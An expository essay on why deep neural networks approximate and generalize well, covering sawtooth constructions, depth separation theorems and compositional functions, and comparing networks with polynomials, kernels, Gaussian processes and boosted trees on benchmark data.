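T(x) = 2x for x ≤ ½ and 2 − 2x for x > ½,

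which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T folds the interval [0, 1] in half and stretches it back to its full length, so x and 1 − x end up in the same place. Whatever we do next therefore shows up twice, the second time in mirror image. T(T(x)) has two teeth, and applying T a total of s times gives a sawtooth Tₛ with 2ˢ⁻¹ teeth of height 1.

To see what sawteeth have to do with x², start with the straight line x, which joins the two end points of the curve, and keep adding points halfway between the existing ones. On a piece of width h, the line is h²/4 above the curve at the middle. Adding a point there lowers the line by exactly that amount at the middle, and by less and less towards the ends of the piece. Because x² bends equally everywhere, the correction is the same on every piece, so all the corrections together form a sawtooth. The first is T₁/4, the second is T₂/16,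 and so on. After m rounds we have

f_m(x) = x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/4² − … − T_m(x)/4ᵐ.

This is the broken line that joins 2ᵐ + 1 evenly spaced points on the curve, so its maximum error is 2^(−2m−2). At x = 0.3, for example, the first three sawteeth are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so f₃(0.3) = 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375, compared with the true value of 0.09.

Nine compositions reduce the error to 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A broken line fitted one piece at a time needs 500 equal pieces to meet the same tolerance if it joins points on the curve, or 354 if we then lower the whole line by half its maximum error.

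As a network, each tent takes two ReLU units, since T(t) = 2·max(0, t) − 4·max(0, t − ½) for t between 0 and 1. A third unit in each layer after the first carries the running total forward. There is also a compromise with two hidden layers. The first layer folds the interval into 19 parts instead of two, and the second adds the same 19-piece correction on each part, which makes 361 pieces. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the sizes are:

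| Hidden layers | Units | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 353 | at least 1,060 |
| 2 | 39 | 459 |
| 9 | 26 | 101 |

Most of the reduction in units comes from the second layer. Yarotsky proves a lower bound with a similar pattern for every target that has a continuous second derivative and isn't a straight line. To approximate such a target within a tolerance ε, a ReLU network with H hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2H)) units. Ignoring constants, the bound for a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is 1,000 units with one hidden layer, 32 with two and 10 with three.

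The nine-layer network doesn't rely on extreme precision, unlike the networks that store a table in the digits of a few weights. Each tent doubles any error in its input, but each sawtooth has only a quarter of the previous one's weight in the sum.

But a polynomial represents x² exactly with three coefficients, so depth only lets ReLU networks approximate efficiently what polynomials already represent exactly. Since we can build products from squares, depth also lets these networks approximate other polynomials efficiently. For smooth functions in general, the number of weights still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

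### Depth separation

A depth separation is a proof that a fairly small deep network can approximate some function that no shallow network of reasonable size can. Two results from around 2016 started most of the later work.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, uses sawteeth. The number of inputs is fixed and can be as low as one. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network computes with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units, while every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units has an average error of at least 1/64. For k = 20, that means 24,012 units in the deep network and more than a million in the shallow one. (Below k = 13, the bound for the shallow network is smaller than the deep network.)

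The proof counts how often a function crosses the level ½. The sawtooth Tₛ crosses it 2ˢ times. A ReLU network with m units in l layers can cross it at most about 2(2m/l)ˡ times, so the number of layers is in the exponent and the number of units only in the base. A function with few crossings stays on one side of ½ while the sawtooth crosses it repeatedly, so the two are on opposite sides about half the time. Composing 20 tent functions takes 40 units and produces more than a million straight pieces, and a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575 units to reproduce them.

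These targets are steep. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), the earlier paper that introduced the construction, gives the slope of the k-fold sawtooth as 2ᵏ. When k is 20, changing x by a millionth can move the output from 0 almost to 1.

*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) compares networks with one and two hidden layers as the number of inputs d grows. The target function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can compute it with a width of order d^(19/4), because the first layer can approximate the sum of the squared inputs and the second can apply a function of one variable to that sum. With one hidden layer, the average squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the width is exponential in d. This holds for practically every activation function and for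 weights of any size.

A unit in a one-hidden-layer network varies in only one direction, so if we write it as a sum of waves, their frequencies all lie on one line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir choose the input distribution so that weighting by it thickens each line into a tube of fixed radius. The target is the same in every direction, so its frequencies are spread evenly over all directions. Far from the origin, a single tube covers only an exponentially small share of these directions when d is large, so the network needs exponentially many units to cover a substantial part of them.

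For ten years, nobody had an exponential separation between two fixed depths unless the shallower network had only one hidden layer. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proves one for every additional layer. The three results compare as follows:

| Result | Inputs | Deeper network | Shallower network | Size the shallower one must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telgarsky | any fixed number | about 2k³ layers, 3k³ units | k layers | 2ᵏ units |
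| Eldan and Shamir | d, growing | 2 hidden layers, width of order d^(19/4) | 1 hidden layer | width exponential in d |
| Safran | d, growing | h + 1 hidden layers, width of order d⁴ | h hidden layers | width 2ᵈ/(2dh) |

Safran's targets have slopes of at most 1, but all the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Rescaling can shorten this distance by making the targets steeper or the required accuracy finer, but at least one of the three has to be exponential in the construction. Similar results for deeper networks with more regular targets and inputs would also settle old questions about threshold circuits (networks of on-off units with yes-or-no inputs), which may be why such results are hard to find.

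How much a second hidden layer helps depends heavily on the distribution of the inputs. Safran cites a result by Hsu and colleagues that, when inputs are spread evenly over the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every target whose slope stays below a fixed constant, to any fixed average error. So an exponential gap between one and two hidden layers needs steeper targets, higher accuracy or a different input distribution. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (2026) shows that, for normally distributed inputs, two hidden layers can approximate its target to a root-mean-square error of ε with a width of order d^2.5·(d + log(1/ε))/ε.

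### Functions built from small functions

Sawteeth and distances from the origin have something in common, which is that we can compute them in simple stages. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, study this property directly. Their example has eight inputs:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

Each of the seven component functions has only two inputs. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if the number of components grows no faster than a power of d and each component has at most a fixed number of inputs.

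If we limit only how steep the functions are, Poggio and colleagues' theorems give order ε^(−d) parameters for a network with one hidden layer and order (d − 1)·ε^(−2) for a deep network that follows the tree. With eight inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 10⁸ parameters against 700, ignoring constants. If the functions have m bounded derivatives, both exponents of ε are divided by m, so a large gap remains.

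The deep network needs so few parameters because it approximates each component separately, and a function of two inputs takes only order ε^(−2) parameters. The components' errors must also stay small as they pass through the tree. In this class, a component's output never changes by more than the larger of the changes in its two inputs, so the errors only add, reaching at most 3ε after three levels. More generally, Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, shows that each later stage can multiply an earlier error by its own slope. With slopes of 2, an error can double at every level, which is tolerable in a balanced tree with only log₂ d levels but not in a chain of d steps.

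The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the two bounds are for different classes of functions. Poggio and colleagues call the shallow bound best possible for the class of all smooth functions of d inputs. Compositionally sparse functions are a small part of that class, and the functions hardest to approximate may not be among them. For compositionally sparse functions, Poggio and colleagues say only that it "seems natural to assume" an exponential lower bound, and they support this with particular examples. Danhofer and colleagues summarise the theorem as if the bound were best possible for compositionally sparse functions.

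Some compositionally sparse functions are easy for shallow networks. A sum of eight one-input functions is compositionally sparse because we can add up the terms in pairs, but a network with one hidden layer can also approximate it by handling each term separately. For other sparse functions, researchers have proved exponential gaps between deep and shallow networks. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) proves such a gap for natural classes of polynomials in n variables, where the number of units grows linearly with n in a deep network and exponentially with one hidden layer.

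A product of many inputs shows why the deep network can be small. Two sigmoid units approximate a square, and two squares give a product, so multiplying two numbers takes four units. Multiplying eight numbers in pairs takes seven multiplications, or 28 units in three hidden layers. Multiplying 1,024 numbers takes 4,092 units in ten layers.

Convolutional networks have a similar structure. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, so the network builds a function of the whole image from functions of few inputs. Poggio and colleagues attribute the exponential advantage to the small patches rather than to the reuse of weights across the image.

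### From programs to networks

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if the number of steps needed to compute it grows at most as a power of the input's length.

The proof follows a computation step by step. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and rewrites one cell of a tape at a time. What a cell contains after a step depends only on a few neighbouring cells and on the state of the machine. We can therefore write the computation as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND and NOT, each with at most three inputs. The number of gates grows as a power of the number of steps. A small network can replace each gate, since for inputs of 0 and 1, AND is max(0, x + y − 1) and NOT is 1 − x. The result is a deep network about the same size as the circuit. For a function of real numbers,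 we first round the inputs and outputs to a fixed number of bits.

Efficiently computable functions are still a tiny minority. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) possible functions, and most of them need more than 10²⁷ gates, because there are far fewer circuits of that size or smaller than there are functions.

Kratsios and colleagues take this further and treat networks as models of computation. Instead of asking how smooth a target is, they ask how many elementary operations it takes to compute it, and then turn those operations into a network. They compare √x with a typical path of Brownian motion, an endlessly jagged random curve. Both have about the same Hölder exponent, ½, so bounds based on smoothness alone treat them alike, even though √x is much simpler. (Classical methods can tell them apart too if they adapt to the target, as the broken line with chosen breakpoints did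 for √x.)

Their main example is finding the shortest route through a network of k towns. The inputs are the road lengths between every pair of towns, and the output is the shortest distance from town 1 to town 2. The standard algorithm starts with the direct road from town 1 to every other town. In each round, it checks whether the route to each town is shorter through some other town. After k − 2 rounds, every distance is correct.

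The algorithm uses only addition and minimum, and each minimum takes one ReLU unit because min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). For ten towns, it runs eight rounds and updates nine distances in each, with eight comparisons per update, so it makes 576 comparisons. A ReLU network can therefore compute the answer exactly with 576 units for the comparisons, plus some that carry values from layer to layer. *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (2026) notes that ReLU networks can exactly simulate any circuit made of additions and maxima or minima. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) shows that, for k towns, one fixed ReLU network can find the distances between all pairs, whatever the road lengths, and that its size grows as k³.

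Ten towns have 45 roads between them, so if we knew only that the answer changes gradually with the road lengths, the general bound for deep ReLU networks would be of order ε^(−45/2) parameters, or about 10⁴⁵ for a tolerance of 0.01. But this is an upper bound for the worst function in a huge class, and Kratsios and colleagues don't show that any particular method needs that many parameters for shortest paths. They also count only operations and nonzero parameters, leaving out numerical precision and the computation used in training. The most compact representation of this function is still the algorithm, which takes about a dozen lines of code.

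### What success suggests about the targets

Any method whose parameters vary continuously with the target needs an impossible number of parameters to approximate an arbitrary smooth function of a million pixel values. Yet networks of practical size classify photographs well, so their targets can't be arbitrary smooth functions. The success of networks is therefore partly evidence about the targets. A stronger version of the argument is that the targets have a compositional structure. Computers and engineers solve hard problems by breaking them into small steps, and deep networks have their largest proven advantages on functions that can be broken down this way.

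The weaker version seems right, although the inputs may be part of the explanation. The curse of dimensionality applies to approximating a function everywhere on the cube, while a classifier only has to work on the kinds of photographs people take, which fill a tiny part of the cube. The argument also applies to other models. If a polynomial or decision tree of modest size predicted well from thousands of input variables, that would also be evidence of structure in the target.

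The stronger version needs more support. Target functions can also avoid the curse of dimensionality by being very smooth, satisfying Barron's condition or depending on only a few inputs, so the success of deep networks alone doesn't favour composition over these explanations. It would be better evidence if deep networks did well where shallow ones of the same size failed, since most of the alternatives would help shallow networks too. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* favours the compositional explanation, partly because researchers who look inside trained networks find what seem to be multi-step algorithms. But it concedes that treating the known examples as typical of the real world rests on "opportunistic assumptions".

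The theorem about computable functions helps little here because it covers too many functions. If almost every function that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time is compositionally sparse, then so are the targets that networks fail on.

### Hand-built targets and the problem of learning

Mathematicians designed the separating functions to be hard for shallow networks, and a sawtooth with a million pieces has no practical use. Later work has found more natural examples. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) uses functions that indicate whether a point lies within a given distance of the origin. Eldan and Shamir's target is close to a sum of such functions. If one hidden layer of moderate width could approximate each of them well, adding up the networks would give an approximation that Eldan and Shamir proved impossible. The products above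 and x² are also natural, though for x² the gap between shallow and deep networks is much smaller than exponential in the number of inputs.

Even where a small deep network exists, training may not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes Telgarsky's result as "an approximation lower bound, not an optimization theorem". For example, the rises and falls of a sawtooth with a million pieces cancel almost completely when we compare it with any slowly varying function, so if a network starts out varying slowly, training provides almost no indication of how to change its weights. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* cites work by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz on fractal-like targets that deep networks can represent but don't learn in practice. It also cites Hanin and Rolnick's finding that ReLU networks typically have far fewer pieces than the maximum possible.

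A function that is efficient to compute may still be infeasible to learn from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem that if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs, whether the method uses networks, polynomials or any other representation. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most cryptographers assume they exist. Danhofer and colleagues argue that learning becomes feasible when the training data also include the results of the intermediate steps, provided that each step is easy to learn.

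Depth guarantees a small representation for many functions that nobody can learn, but some functions that need depth can also be learned efficiently. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks whose depth grows as the logarithm of the problem size can efficiently learn a class of "deep quadratic functions", some of which networks of constant depth and polynomial width can't even approximate. This is a counterexample to the suspicion that every function separating deep from shallow networks is unlearnable, though the proof covers only one specially defined class.

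### Composition without neurons

Polynomials benefit from composition too. Take q(x) = 4x(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 like the tent, but smoothly. Applying q ten times gives a polynomial of degree 1,024 with 512 humps of height 1. Expanded, this polynomial has up to 1,025 coefficients, but it can be computed by using one short formula ten times. Similarly, repeated squaring produces x¹⁰²⁴ from ten multiplications. Telgarsky uses the same comparison to explain the advantage of deep networks, since composing two polynomials multiplies their degrees, while adding them gives a degree no higher than the larger of the two.

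Telgarsky's theorem also covers sums of decision trees, which need more than order 2^(k³) nodes in total to match the deep network, because summing trees only adds their numbers of pieces. This separates deep networks from a popular competitor, at least on sawtooth functions, but the theorem also separates them from networks with one hidden layer, which are equally universal.

Tree tensor networks, which physicists and numerical analysts use, are hierarchical but don't have neurons in the usual sense. Suppose we have eight inputs and start with the powers 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ of each. A full polynomial in these has 5⁸ = 390,625 coefficients. A tree tensor network joins the inputs in pairs, then joins the results in pairs until there is a single output. Each join multiplies every number from one side by every number from the other, and all but the last pass on five weighted sums of the 25 products.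 Those six joins have 125 parameters each, and the last, which produces only one sum, has 25, for a total of 775. A network of this size can't represent every such polynomial, but it can represent many that have a suitable hierarchical structure. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) cites approximation results for tree tensor networks on both compositional and ordinary smooth functions.

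## What separates the methods when they learn from data

In most of the comparisons so far, we assumed we could evaluate the target anywhere. A method that learns from data has only a finite list of examples, each an input and a value, and the values are usually noisy.

Suppose the examples are three exact points on x²: 0 at x = 0, ¼ at x = ½ and 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.8, the target is 0.64. The broken line through the three points gives 0.70, the step function that copies the nearest example gives 1, and the polynomial x² + 10x(x − ½)(x − 1) gives 0.16. All three functions fit the examples perfectly, so the prediction depends on which of the many well-fitting functions a method selects. A method's tendency to select some functions over others is its inductive bias. If the examples are noisy, even the true target misses them, so the method must also include a rule for how closely to fit them.

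Wei, Chen and Ma (2022), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, propose a stricter notion of approximation. A family of functions meets it if, for every target in a class, the best fit to n random examples has an average error of at most ε with probability 0.99. They prove that ReLU networks meet it when the targets are circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. The number of examples needed grows as a power of the circuit's size but only as the logarithm of the network's width, so making the network much wider than necessary does little harm. The proof assumes that training finds the best fit, under a measure of error that they admit is intractable to minimise. It also doesn't cover the other methods, so it can't show that networks need fewer examples.

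### Nearest neighbours and kernels

Universal consistency is a stronger guarantee than universality, because it concerns the function a method selects. If we measure squared error, the best possible prediction at an input is the average value of all cases with that input. A method is universally consistent if its expected error approaches that of the best possible prediction as the number of examples grows, for any source of data whose values have finite variance.

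Charles Stone published the first result of this kind in 1977, for a rule simple enough to apply by hand. The rule predicts the value at x by averaging the values of the k examples whose inputs are nearest to x. It is universally consistent if, as the number of examples n grows, k grows without limit and k/n shrinks to zero.

Both conditions matter. Suppose the function is again x², with evenly spaced examples and noise of typical size 0.1. With k = 1, the prediction includes the full noise of a single example, so it is off by about 0.1 however many examples there are. With 1,000 examples and k = 100, averaging reduces the noise to 0.01. But the 100 neighbours of x = 1 all lie between 0.9 and 1, where x² averages 0.903, so the prediction at x = 1 is almost 0.1 too low. With 100,000 examples and k = 1,000, the noise falls to 0.003 and the shortfall at x = 1 falls to 0.01.

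Kernel methods also predict from similar examples, but they fit a separate coefficient for each one. A kernel K(x, x′) is a formula for the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 over a distance of a few times ℓ. The prediction is

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

Requiring f to match all n values gives n linear equations for the n coefficients. These equations have exactly one solution when the kernel is Gaussian and the inputs are distinct. Sums of Gaussian bumps are universal approximators. A Gaussian process, the probabilistic version of the method, treats the target as a random function whose values at similar inputs are strongly correlated. Its average prediction has the same form as f.

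András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi proved in 1993 that classifiers built from one-hidden-layer networks are universally consistent if the networks grow suitably with n and training finds the weights that make the fewest errors on the training data. Ingo Steinwart proved in 2002 that support vector machines, which use kernels for classification, are universally consistent with the Gaussian kernel if their settings change suitably with n. So networks share this guarantee, too, with much simpler methods.

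The guarantee is also weak because it only concerns the limit. If examples with ten input variables are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them needs sides 0.63 times as long, so the "nearest" neighbours are not near. *Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets* (Cheng, Matloff and colleagues, 2019) dismisses universal approximation theorems on similar grounds, as little more than statements of consistency. It compares the sample median and mean as estimates of the centre of a bell curve. Both are consistent, but the mean needs only 64% as much data to reach the same accuracy.

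### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a good fit to the examples reveals. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with another 10,000 for testing. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Without any measures against overfitting, the results were:

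| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

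Random labels are unrelated to the photographs, so accuracy on new photographs could be no better than chance, which is 10%. The networks still memorised the labels, and training took only slightly longer. They also memorised labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.2% of the random labels.

Since the network can fit nonsense this well, a limit on what it can fit doesn't explain why it predicts well on real data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual measures of a family's capacity, such as the VC dimension, cannot explain the difference in prediction between the two runs, because both use the same family.

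When trained on the true labels, all four networks fit the training photographs perfectly. The fully connected network with three hidden layers has slightly more parameters than Inception, yet it classifies only 52% of new photographs correctly, compared with 86% for Inception. Their designs build in different preferences. A convolutional network such as Inception reuses its weights across the image, so what it learns about an ear in one corner carries over to the other corners.

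Zhang and colleagues also proved that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any n labels on inputs of d numbers. They choose a weighted sum of the inputs that takes a different value on every example, and put one breakpoint just before each value. Going from left to right, each new unit corrects the network's output on the next example without changing its output on the earlier ones. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights. A polynomial in the same weighted sum needs only n + d numbers, or 52,352, so the ability to memorise, like universality, is not special to networks.

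### A polynomial with graded penalties

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the whole pattern, and not only the memorising, appears in other methods too. The simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w₁₅₀x¹⁵⁰. Its coefficients minimise

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / (2σ²) + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

The first sum runs over the examples and measures the misfit. A small σ gives misfit a large weight, so the polynomial passes through the examples if it can. The second sum runs over the coefficients, and the factor γʲ penalizes high powers more than low ones. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the penalty if it is on x, but about 10 if it is on x¹⁰. Wilson calls the penalty a soft inductive bias because it rules nothing out.

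Suppose there are two training examples, with value 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and σ is so small that the fit is exact. Then w₀ = 0 and the other 150 coefficients add up to 1. The penalty is smallest when wⱼ is proportional to 1/γʲ. If γ = 10, the coefficients are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, and the prediction at x = ½ is 0.474, close to the 0.5 that a straight line would give. With γ = 100 it is 0.497. If every power is penalized equally (γ = 1), all the coefficients are 1/150 and the prediction is 0.007, because the curve stays near zero until just before x = 1. The family, the number of parameters and the training error are the same in all three cases.

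In Wilson's tests, the polynomial of degree 150 fits both simple and complicated curves reasonably well, and pure noise perfectly. Another test compared polynomials of degree 2 and 15 with a penalised one of degree 15, on three targets and a range of sample sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others every time.

For the photographs, Wilson relies on *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, in which Wilson and Izmailov (2020) fitted a Gaussian process to CIFAR-10. With random labels, it got 100% on the training photographs and 10.4% on new ones. With the true labels, it got 72.8% and 54.3%. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had already found the same contrast between true and random labels in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. But the Gaussian process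 does not match the accuracy of the best networks. Its 54.3% is close to the fully connected networks in the table and far below the convolutional ones.

The preference can also arise without an explicit penalty. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, explain that gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero, ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Doubling a basis function halves the coefficient it needs, so gradient descent uses it more readily. Replacing xʲ by xʲ/γ^(j/2) therefore has the same effect as Wilson's graded penalty when the fit is exact.

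Lavie and colleagues fit noisy samples with Legendre polynomials (a rearrangement of the ordinary powers) of increasing degree. The error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak when there are as many coefficients as examples, and then falls again. People often associate this pattern, called "double descent", with deep learning too. Before the peak, the error depends heavily on the number of coefficients and not on the scaling of the basis, but well beyond the peak it depends mostly on the scaling.

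### A bound based on description length

Wilson also answers the challenge about capacity with an older kind of bound, which depends on the function selected instead of on everything the family could fit. Before seeing the data, we fix a code that describes each function in some number of bits b. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

error rate on new data ≤ training error rate + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

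For each function, the chance that n examples mislead us this badly about it is at most δ/2ᵇ. The proof adds up these chances. In a code where no description is the beginning of another, the numbers 1/2ᵇ add up to at most 1, so the total chance is at most δ.

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is below 0.1 if the function can be described in at most about 1,400 bits. Memorising random labels from ten classes generally takes at least 166,000 bits. The term then exceeds 1 and the bound gives no guarantee, which is correct for random labels. Writing out Inception's 1.6 million weights at 32 bits each would make the term about 19, so the bound is useful for networks only if their trained weights compress extremely well. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to at most 16.6%.

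The formula applies equally to a network, a polynomial or a decision tree with a short description. If networks have an advantage here, it is that networks with short descriptions fit the data we care about unusually well. Wilson thinks they do, and that larger networks favour simple functions even more strongly, but calls the reason an open question.

### Learned features

If memorising and double descent aren't distinctive of neural networks, they can't explain why networks do so much better on photographs. Wilson mainly credits representation learning, which means fitting the basis functions themselves. Fitting the breakpoints in piecewise-linear regression is a small example. In a network, all the weights in the earlier layers shape these functions, or features, whereas an ordinary kernel method has a fixed basis.

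We can think of this as fitting a measure of similarity. Suppose the task is to estimate the angle of a face from a photograph. Photographs of two people facing the same way may have very different pixels, so a method that compares pixels will not treat them as similar. If a network learns the task, its deeper layers represent the two photographs by similar numbers. Comparing pixels would be good enough to predict an angle of 60 degrees if the training data had plenty of faces at 59 and 61 degrees. Wilson argues that learned similarity also works when all the examples are at distant angles.

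But kernels can learn features too. We can fit a kernel to the data, for example by estimating which frequencies are important, and Wilson describes this as effective when there are few inputs. We can also feed a network's output into a kernel and train both together. Wilson and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2016, on the face problem itself, so the example doesn't separate networks from kernels as cleanly as it first appears to. Wilson claims only that networks are a relatively efficient way to learn features from many inputs, and concedes that it is "not entirely clear why". One suggestion is that their layers match the hierarchical, or compositional, structure of many real problems.

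A neural network does not always learn features. Lavie and colleagues describe a "lazy" regime, in which the hidden layers are extremely wide and the weights barely change during training. The network then behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. In the "rich" regime, the features adapt to the target, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed if the initial kernel suits the task poorly.

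Wilson's second distinction is that neural networks work well on a wide range of problems. Researchers used to design features by hand for each field, and later a different type of network for each. Now they use transformers, the networks behind language models, for almost everything. Averaged over all conceivable data sets, no method beats any other (the "no free lunch" theorems), so success on this many problems must mean that the functions these networks tend to learn suit the data sets that actually occur. Wilson suggests that both tend to be simple, in the sense of having short descriptions.

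Transformers can also learn in context, using examples in their input to make predictions for new cases without changing any weights. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast a series of numbers about as well as some models built for forecasting. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel does something similar, but it always uses the same measure of similarity. Wilson compares a trained transformer to a large collection of Gaussian processes with different kernels, combined to suit the examples.

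### Polynomial regression against networks

Cheng and colleagues argue that networks are essentially polynomial regression, since each layer raises the degree of a polynomial that approximates the output. They recommend fitting polynomials directly, and report that these matched or beat networks on every data set they tried. On 1,030 samples of concrete, a quadratic's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured strength, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for two networks. In recognising letters from 16 measurements of their shape, a quadratic was right 90.3% of the time and the best network 78.3%.

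The letter-recognition results mostly show how badly the networks trained. With default settings, one network reached only 44.8% accuracy, while a first-degree polynomial reached 72.9%, even though a network of that size could have represented a model at least as good. Cheng and colleagues tested only small networks, tried few settings, and left out convolutional networks except in a preliminary look at images. In that preliminary work, a quadratic model reached 98.7% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but Zhang and colleagues had already reported 99.4% for a kernel method.

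Their own data also count against treating the methods as the same. When they predicted athletes' final ranks on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.07 for a polynomial of degree 1, 0.08 for a network and 87 for a polynomial of degree 4. They used ordinary least squares without penalties, so nothing limited the coefficients of the high powers. The study is fair evidence that quadratics are worth trying on small tables of data and that they can predict better than a poorly tuned network, but it is much weaker evidence about what well-trained networks can do.

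### Kernels against networks on images

*Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) allows a closer comparison. As the layers of a network with random weights get wider, the functions it computes approach a Gaussian process. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* compares trained networks with these matching processes on CIFAR-10, counting only networks that fit the training photographs perfectly:

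| Design | Test error, Gaussian process | Test error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.06% | 45.52% |
| Convolutional, small learning rate | 32.86% | 33.31% |
| Convolutional, large learning rate | 32.86% | 24.76% |
| Convolutional with pooling | 22.57% | 14.85% |

The Gaussian process does better than the fully connected network and matches a convolutional network that trains in small steps. The convolutional network does clearly better when it trains in larger steps or uses pooling, which combines the outputs from neighbouring positions in the image. This fits the idea that learned features give networks their advantage, since small steps keep a wide network close to the lazy regime. But the design matters at least as much, since going from the fully connected process to the one with pooling removes almost half the errors without any learned features.

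Zhang and colleagues found an even larger effect of this kind. A Gaussian kernel applied to raw pixels had a test error of 46%. When they first passed the photographs through 32,000 random, untrained convolutional filters, the error fell to 17%, and a penalty on large coefficients reduced it to 15%. The trained Inception network had an error of 14%, which fell to 11% with artificially varied training images.

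These are old results on small images, and the difference in scale has become much more important since. An exact kernel method has to store the similarity of every pair of examples, which took 30 gigabytes for MNIST and would take about 13 terabytes for the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. Networks process examples in small batches and can keep learning from more of them. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a convolutional network had the correct label among its five guesses for about 85% of photographs. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, reached about 74%, and Wilson credits this gap with renewing interest in networks. By 2020, networks first trained on huge outside collections of images were more than 99% accurate on CIFAR-10. Part of that lead comes from extra data and computing power, but being able to use them is itself an advantage over exact kernel methods.

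### Boosted trees against networks on tables

For tables of business or medical records, where each column is a separate measurement or category, the main alternative to neural networks is boosted decision trees. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that remain. The sum of the trees is a step function with fitted breakpoints, so step functions, one of the oldest universal approximators, are still competitive on this kind of data.

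The largest comparison, *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also includes TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Like other tabular "foundation models", TabPFN learns in context, meaning that it makes predictions for a new task without gradient updates specific to that task (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026). On the 1,815 data sets small enough for TabPFN, boosted trees came first on 31.6%, conventionally trained networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%.

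Jiang and colleagues arrived at this near-tie by taking the best score from several tree methods and from several networks, but they had only one version of TabPFN, so trees and networks had more chances to win. TabPFN had the best average rank, followed by the trees. The researchers also left all methods at their standard settings, so the shares could change with tuning. With fewer than 50 data sets, the order of the methods varied greatly between random selections. This may explain why earlier studies, some with as few as five data sets, contradicted each other.

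The best method depended on the type of data. Conventional networks won on larger tables, which averaged 8,260 rows, and on tables with many categories. The tables where TabPFN won averaged 2,773 rows. Trees did best where the numerical columns were most skewed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that trees split a column using only the order of its values, not their spacing. This explanation is uncertain, however, because they had already transformed the numerical columns for every method to even out such irregularities.

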